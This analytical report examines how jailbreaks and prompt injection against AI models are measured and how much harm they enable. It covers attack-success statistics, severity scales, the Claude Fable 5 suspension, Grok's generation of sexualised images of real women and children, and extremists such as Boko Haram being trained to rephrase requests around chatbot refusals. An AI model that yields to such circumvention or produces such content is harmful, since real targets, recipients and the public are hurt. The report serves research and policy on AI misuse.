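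This is compatible with FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol because the two organisations tested against different kinds of attacker. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and sent the same ones to every model. It left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on a particular model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The institute's testers can spend hours on one model and learn from each failure. The institute has also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

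The targets differed as well. FAR.AI tested the version of GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers in mid-July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks from the pre-launch rounds. FAR.AI also sent its requests through an ordinary chat interface, while the institute's jailbreaks supported long tasks in which the model used tools.

By Davies's account, a universal jailbreak has to get a user through a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model. That is arguably harder than getting 54 separate answers out of 72, so a looser definition of "universal" on the institute's side probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI says it concentrates on jailbreaks of this kind because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would lose time and get worse results.

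FAR.AI's paper describes the safeguards of the best models as "still imperfect", though much more robust than earlier ones. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and helped write its paper, cites a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Every leading model so far has been possible to jailbreak, so the time or money required is more informative than whether it can be done. In Davies's figures, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

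FAR.AI's ranking would probably also hold against skilled, adaptive attackers, because the gap between the two pairs of models is large. This is less certain, though, since nobody has published a test in which the same experts spend equal time on all four models.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

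| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a model always answers one request in 200 and never answers the other 199. The attacker's average success rate is 0.5%, but repeating one of those 199 requests will never work. Similar attempts also tend to fail for the same reason, so the table may exaggerate the danger. It may also do so because a deployer could notice 200 suspicious requests from one account and close the account before the attacker succeeds. The table would understate the danger from a person who learns from each refusal and so has a better chance on the next attempt.

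In a 2025 contest, participants got every AI agent to break its policies, although only roughly 3% of their attempts succeeded. They made more than 2 million attempts and succeeded about 60,000 times, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results.

### Prompt injection needs its own figures

The contest also showed why success rates for users' own prompts and for planted text should not be averaged together. The Decoder reports that instructions hidden in websites, PDFs or emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The models tested are now old, but the two attacks still exploit different weaknesses. An attacker may plant a request that is harmless in itself, such as forwarding a file, so it may never trigger the model's refusal training.

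Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, most of which don't concern harmful content. iAfrica reports that in the tracker's prompt injection test, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

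These percentages are hard to compare with rates per attempt. If "within 15 attacks" means that at least one of the 15 worked, and the attacks were independent, then 94.3% corresponds to a success rate of about 17% per attack, and 2.3% to about 0.16%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the figure more loosely, as the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could also mean an average. In that case, almost every attack on Nemotron succeeded.

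Gemini did well in Gray Swan's test and poorly in FAR.AI's, but the results don't conflict. Gray Swan tested a newer generation of Gemini against planted instructions, while FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Gray Swan's result is more relevant to a company choosing a model to read its email. The tracker found that safeguards against requests about chemical and biological weapons weaken under sustained pressure, but iAfrica gives no rates.

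### Counting harmless requests too

Jailbreaks would never succeed against a model that refused every request. To detect such over-refusal, Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a history of that crime. Experts wrote each harmful request as a single manipulated message, covering weapons, political violence and terrorism, or criminal and financial activities.

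Each harmful request has four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer's content. Three language models vote on every question, and the share of "yes" results is the answer's harm score. A model's average risk score is the mean harm score of all its answers. This is not an attack success rate, because a score of 20 could mean that one answer in five was fully harmful or that every answer contained a fifth of the harmful material. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests the model refused.

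| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

In this selection, each model with a lower risk score also refused more harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused about a fifth of them. The trade-off doesn't always hold across the full leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o3 on both measures, scoring 30.41 for risk and 13.16 for refusing harmless requests, so a developer can sometimes improve one score without worsening the other.

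These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the lowest risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to about 8. Some newer models score higher, including Meta's Muse Spark at 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, at 20.52, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Some of the progress may come from developers training on the 500 prompts that Scale AI has published. Scale AI keeps other prompts private to limit this.

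FAR.AI's leaderboard has no over-refusal score, so it doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved their zeros partly by refusing legitimate questions. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI tested the model without its monitors, which can also block harmless answers.

### How common manipulation is in real use

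No reliable public figure exists for how often people manipulate deployed models or how often they succeed. There are only individual cases, which show that serious attackers use the technique. Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 companies and government agencies, according to The Indian Express. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and they say that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

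Test results can't fill the gap, because they only measure how often attempts succeed. The number of harmful answers in real use also depends on how many people try. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 5% of manipulation attempts succeed. If one conversation in 100,000 contains an attempt, there are 100 attempts and 5 harmful answers a day. If one in 1,000 does, the same success rate produces 500 harmful answers a day.

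Real attacks also differ from the ones testers sample. Many people probably try something they saw online, fail and give up. Others keep trying, or switch to whichever model is easiest to manipulate, so an average over several models may understate what a determined person can get. An attacker can also download an open model and remove its refusals, without manipulating any prompts.

Developers could try to estimate the rate from their conversation logs, but rare events are difficult to count. A judge that wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, as FAR.AI's did, would raise about 230,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations a day, far more than the 5 or 500 real successes. FAR.AI measured that error rate on answers to harmful requests, and a judge should make far fewer mistakes on answers about recipes and homework. But even one mistake in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms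 a day, which people would have to check to get a trustworthy count.

Outside researchers have even less information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of weapons-related jailbreaks under confidentiality agreements that can keep findings secret indefinitely. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from users and outside researchers, notify every affected developer, and publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. The public currently has no statistics on either jailbreak discoveries or misuse, and the clearinghouse would provide only the former.

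## How much harm does a successful manipulation make possible?

When a judge counts a jailbreak as a success, the model has produced a harmful answer, but nobody has necessarily been hurt. If the answer consists of instructions or malicious code, several more things have to happen before it hurts anyone.

### From an answer to an act

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get a malicious program. The program has to work, the user needs the skill and equipment to run it, and he has to decide to use it against somebody. The probability of harm is the product of these steps:

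p(harm) = p(the answer is accurate) × p(the person can use it, if accurate) × p(the person acts, if able)

In an invented example, 100 people try to jailbreak a model to get a program for an attack. Half of them get a working program, a fifth of those can use it, and half of those go ahead, which makes 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 attacks. If four of the five attackers would have found an equally good program elsewhere, the jailbreak added one attack. Researchers use the term "capability gain", or "uplift", for what a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what other available tools already allow. The other four attackers also get uplift if the jailbreak lets them work faster or reach more victims.

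The size of the gain depends on which tools count as available, such as a library, a search engine, an open model or another company's chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, treats the choice of this baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). FAR.AI argues in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest leading models people can reach. Jailbreaking a well-protected model adds little if an equally capable one with poor safeguards is easy to reach.

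Causing harm takes fewer human steps when the manipulated model can use tools. A chatbot that only writes text leaves the remaining steps to a person, but an agent with access to a company's files can carry out some of them itself. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on consequences such as unauthorised access, not on the jailbreak technique alone.

Some content does harm without any further steps. A sexual image of a real person wrongs her as soon as someone makes it. It doesn't have to be accurate, and nobody has to learn how to use it. If the man who made the image could have made it with another app, the jailbreak may not have increased the number of such images, but this image still wrongs her.

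### Are jailbroken answers any good?

The accuracy of a jailbroken answer about weapons is hard to check, since only an expert can tell whether the instructions would work and nobody should try them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

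The researchers induced the refusals in three ways. In some tests the system prompt banned the subject, and in others they fine-tuned the model to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on Anthropic's safety training and reworded ordinary arithmetic problems to seem to be about bombs or drugs. Odd wording might confuse a model, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the questions whose harmless version the model answered correctly.

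The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics questions right. The most damaging of the eight jailbreaks cut that by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced its accuracy, so the refusal training itself can't have destroyed the model's ability. Some jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

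Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, and harder problems did not consistently increase the loss. Ranking jailbreaks by success rate therefore can't show which ones give the most accurate answers.

Small losses in accuracy matter most in long tasks. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model normally gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be right about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of each step by 26%, to about 70%, all ten will be right only about 3% of the time. An expert might notice and correct the mistakes, but a beginner, who most needs the model's help, probably wouldn't.

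This is only slightly reassuring. Attackers can choose a method with a low tax, and those who can test their results, as a programmer can by running the code, will learn which methods those are. The models tested date from 2024 and the questions were harmless, so the tax could be larger or smaller when current models answer real weapons questions. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training, which would provide a baseline for measuring the tax on dangerous tasks.

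### A laboratory trial with novices

Accurate instructions are of little use to someone who can't follow them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI tools, and the other 77 had the internet and the leading language models.

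The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

The trial used the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. Their safety classifiers, a kind of filter, were off, so participants didn't have to bypass them or accept less accurate answers as a result. The trial therefore comes close to measuring how much a perfect jailbreak of the filters would have helped a beginner.

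The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial leaves open whether the models made a difference. With nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than they expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

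The other measurements lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the group with language models. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

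The participants' experience helps explain why the gain wasn't larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot these errors. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less.

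So the trial is good evidence against a very large gain for novices from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It can't establish what someone could do with the far more capable models of late 2026, or with software that uses a model to guide them through the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

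The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer, and little about cyberattacks, where the model's output can be the working tool and the attacker needs no manual skill.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over how much additional harm a jailbreak had made possible led to the withdrawal of a leading model. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is one party's account.

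On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might use to break in, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

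The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, placed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began.

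Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also spotted the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration. The company says that its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within this margin. By this account, the technique let users do routine defensive work that they could already have done with other models.

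The government treated the finding as serious enough to justify immediate restrictions, though Anthropic's account doesn't explain the government's reasoning. There is a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, and those safeguards had just failed. On 12 June outsiders could not be sure that the technique would produce only routine work, and the comparison with weaker models came from the two-week review that followed.

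The two positions are partly about different questions. Anthropic's tests show that the outputs in Amazon's report added little or nothing. They show less about what a determined attacker could have got from the same technique with more time. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but a handful of examples can't rule out that it could. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't establish how serious this failure was.

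On the available evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the outputs, because the comparison is specific and others can repeat it with commercially available models. Anthropic still has an obvious interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain more generally that AI companies dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide alone how quickly to respond.

Before relaunching Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If the jailbreak added nothing to what other models could already do, the classifier probably prevented little harm in this case, while making Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers.

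### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), hoping that developers and governments could use it to discuss the next such finding in the same terms. Software security already has a similar standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the two.

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

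- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. A jailbreak with a high jailbreak tax would lose points here.
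- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. It concerns skill at using language models, while capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could therefore help only expert hackers and yet be easy for them to use.
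- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

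Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in software that a huge number of computer systems used for recording events. It became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's three imagined cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and it finds the flaw, which no other tool can find, so the jailbreak gets a more severe rating. In the third case, someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same result, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

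Log4Shell is a convenient example because the baseline moved for defenders as well as attackers. Once scanners could detect the flaw, companies could find and repair it in their own systems. But the baseline can also move because other models have poor safeguards. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with equally poor safeguards. Each could point to the other's model and argue that a jailbreak of its own gives attackers nothing new, although attackers would be worse off if both companies fixed their safeguards. A scale that compares each jailbreak with the available alternatives measures the marginal effect of one fix, and it can miss the harm that the models make possible together.

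If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would probably have scored at or near CJS-0. This doesn't discredit the scale, since a company would naturally write down the test it thought people should have applied. But a government that disputed the comparison with other models would also dispute the score, so agreeing on the scale would have narrowed the disagreement to a question both sides could test, without ending it.

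### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, which also covers only cyberattacks. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Two scores measure severity and two measure likelihood.

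| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
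| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other factors. A jailbreak that offers nothing new can't earn a high rating by being well known and easy to use. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for a gain of exactly zero. Above zero, it adds the scores, so a jailbreak with a small gain could outrank one with a large gain if it were broader, easier to use and better known. The Forum's ceiling should limit this.

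Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this as a service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better than they do. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero gain can still do harm, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security procedures. The baseline changes here too, so zero gain may describe very different abilities in 2026 and 2028.

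The Forum's top score for capability gain is based on how close the jailbroken model comes to the same model without safeguards, while Anthropic's is based on whether the output would help an expert. The Forum's measure is nearly the inverse of the jailbreak tax, since a jailbreak with no tax restores everything the model can do. It is also easier for developers to measure, because they can run the unprotected model on the same tasks. However, it isn't enough on its own, because a jailbreak might fully unlock a weak model and still offer nothing that a search engine doesn't. In that case, the bottom score seems to fit better than the top one.

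The Forum is taking comments on the framework's first release, version 1.0, until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's July draft strikingly similar to the framework and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but found no confirmation that one grew out of the other.

### Images, hate and self-harm

Neither scale claims to cover content other than cyberattacks. Applying them to it anyway shows how much they depend on the longer chain.

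When the office worker manipulates an image tool to get a sexual picture of a colleague, the capability gain is zero because other apps can make such pictures. Under Anthropic's rule, the scoring stops there. The baseline also moves, so each jailbreak would be scored as less severe as more tools produced these pictures, although the number of people in them would be rising. Even if the jailbreak lowered the picture's quality, that wouldn't protect the colleague much.

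Hateful messages would also nearly always score zero for capability gain, because anyone can write an insult without a model's help. But a model can write thousands of different messages, each aimed at a particular person, which may achieve something that one person writing alone could not. The score could reflect this if the scorer compared whole campaigns instead of single messages.

Self-harm fits these scales least well, because they assume an attacker who wants to hurt somebody else and may lack the skill. A distressed user who gets past a chatbot's safeguards may be both the person who manipulates the prompt and the person it endangers. The more useful question is whether the answer makes this user more likely to self-harm than the safeguarded reply would have, not whether it would impress an expert.

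Older measures that cover such content don't account for what other tools can do. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts on subjects including hate speech, self-harm and harm to children. It sorted violations into high and low harm and ranked models only by the high-harm ones. *Quantifying the Unruly*, from 0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a score based on severity, flexibility and real-world impact. The score is higher for techniques that work across many subjects and many companies' models.

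For content that harms people directly, it would make more sense to judge severity by the content itself and the number of people it reaches. The axes for breadth, ease of use and discoverability could stay, since a simple, well-known technique will probably produce more victims than an obscure one. The comparison with other tools would still help a developer estimate how many pictures a fix would prevent, but it shouldn't reduce the severity of a picture to zero.

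## Who is harmed by the content?

Some victims of harmful content typed the prompt themselves, and others have never used a chatbot. The victim's relation to the prompter affects who notices the harm and who has a reason to report it, and therefore which cases become public.

| Person harmed | Relation to the prompter | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The prompter picks them out, and they take no part in the conversation | A woman whose photo a stranger alters | The woman, if she ever sees the picture |
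| Recipient | Reads or watches what the prompter sends out | A voter who believes a fabricated interview | Often nobody |
| Prompter | The same person | A distressed user who gets encouragement to self-harm | Family or friends, perhaps too late |
| Honest user | Asks an ordinary question, but an outsider's planted text changes the answer | A customer who gets a fraudster's phone number | The customer, after losing money |
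| Deployer | Offers the product | A shop whose assistant insults people | The shop, once complaints arrive |

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The best-documented case of harm to targets began in late December 2025, when people on X started asking Grok to alter photos of real women and children. xAI had recently given Grok an image-editing feature. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), Grok responded to requests as simple as "remove her clothes".

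Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

Grok usually posted these pictures where the person in them could see them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. About 95% of the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person who called on Grok had not written the original post. A woman who had shared a photo of herself could find an altered version directly beneath it, which made her both the target and a recipient. Bouchaud also describes teenagers who posted a photo with an innocent request,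 such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked for humiliating or sexual versions, and Grok produced them.

Most of these users got the pictures with a plain request and didn't have to defeat a safeguard, even though the pictures broke X's stated policy of zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity. Users did coach each other on prompts, according to The Guardian, but since plain requests already worked, clever wording can't explain most of the harm. The Guardian also reported on a sample of about 500 posts, collected by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of women or minors. The episode is better evidence of how many people will ask for such pictures when nothing stops them than of how well jailbreaks work.

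### How many images, and of whom

Three groups, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), estimated how many of the images were sexual. Musk sued the CCDH, a research and campaigning organisation, in 2023 over its work on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

| Who | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
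| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to all of Grok's images | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children, or about 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | An AI model described each image; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The results differ partly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. The CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition of "sexualised" covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include a request to put a politician in swimming trunks as a joke.

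The CCDH's figure for children needs the most care because it is extrapolated from 101 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces part of the calculation. The CCDH classified 12,995 images in its sample as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3,002,700 on X, so each sampled image represents about 231. Multiplying the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample by 231 gives an estimate of about 23,300.

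The sample contained 101 such images, but chance alone could easily have made it 80 or 120, so the 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for errors in judging age, which is hard to do from a picture. Bouchaud checked the images of apparent minors by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of his sample, compared with the CCDH's 0.5%. His category was narrower, and most of his images came from before the surge.

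Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, has since presented this estimate as fact, writing that Grok produced "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. But that figure is the middle of the estimated range, not the minimum, and the category counted includes swimwear and is not a legal one. Even the low end of the range would be an appalling number of images for eleven days.

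Most of the people in the pictures were not famous; Bouchaud's model recognised a public figure in only 6% of images. About four-fifths of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and 92% of all the women looked younger than 30. The users asking for images seem to have been mostly men. Only 30% of them had a face in their profile picture, and 83% of those appeared male.

None of the three estimates gives the number of victims, because one woman could appear in a single picture or in hundreds. Conger and colleagues cite a forum for sexual deepfakes that at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok produced more than 43,000 such images within days, although a video takes more effort than a still image. Nobody has published how many people Grok's images show.

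### What X, xAI and regulators did

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's own account admitted "lapses in safeguards" in a post in early January. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer has found. X put the responsibility on users, warning in a statement quoted by TechSpot that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

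On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism points out that paying users could still undress strangers in images. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. When they published on 22 January, Grok's separate app and website were still making sexual images in private.

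Those restrictions gave users a safeguard to get around, but it was not always a strong one. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

Several governments opened investigations, and some countries banned Grok. The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January and had not reached a decision by October. It could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of a gap in British law on chatbots. After contact with Ofcom, the company, now called SpaceXAI, restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in the standalone service too. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

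### Propaganda and fabricated evidence

Recipients are harder to identify than targets because they may never learn that a model produced what they saw. The Indian Express reports that people have used AI systems with weak safeguards to spread fake interviews and fabricated evidence from wars. Three years earlier, far-right extremists were discussing how to get AI content past social media moderators.

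Bouchaud found images among Grok's output that glorified the Nazis and the Islamic State (IS), including execution scenes. Here too, users asked openly. One told Grok to replace a Nazi flag in a picture with an IS flag. Other images combined propaganda with harassment. Indicator reports that Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor, which degraded her and could distress any Jewish person who saw it.

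*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* describes research by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats. The researchers saw supporters of extremist groups exchanging prompts, working together to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and splitting the cost of subscriptions.

This evidence shows that people make such material and want more of it, but not how many recipients believed a fake interview or joined a group because of a picture. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to write a complete disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, but that was a demonstration and deceived no voters.

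### Does Boko Haram train its members in jailbreaking?

Content can also hurt people through violence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking. That report appears to be based on a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

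Former Boko Haram members described jailbreaking training that reached only a small number of people. Foreign operatives, including some linked to IS, visited camps and trained selected commanders. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers provided laptops and explained how to write prompts and get around refusals. Each of the two main factions then set up specialist teams, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at 5 to 20 people. The teams questioned chatbots for the rest of the group and trained other commanders, while ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools.

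Much of what the group asked chatbots for needed no jailbreak. In one case, fighters wanted to get motorcycles across the defensive trenches around army bases. A chatbot's advice on modifying the motorcycles and practising the jump would be harmless if given to a stunt rider. Requests about explosives are different. A former commander told Juelich that AI had suggested chemicals that made the group's bombs more powerful. Former members said chatbots sometimes refused, and trained users would then rephrase the request, ask their outside trainers for help, or switch to another account.

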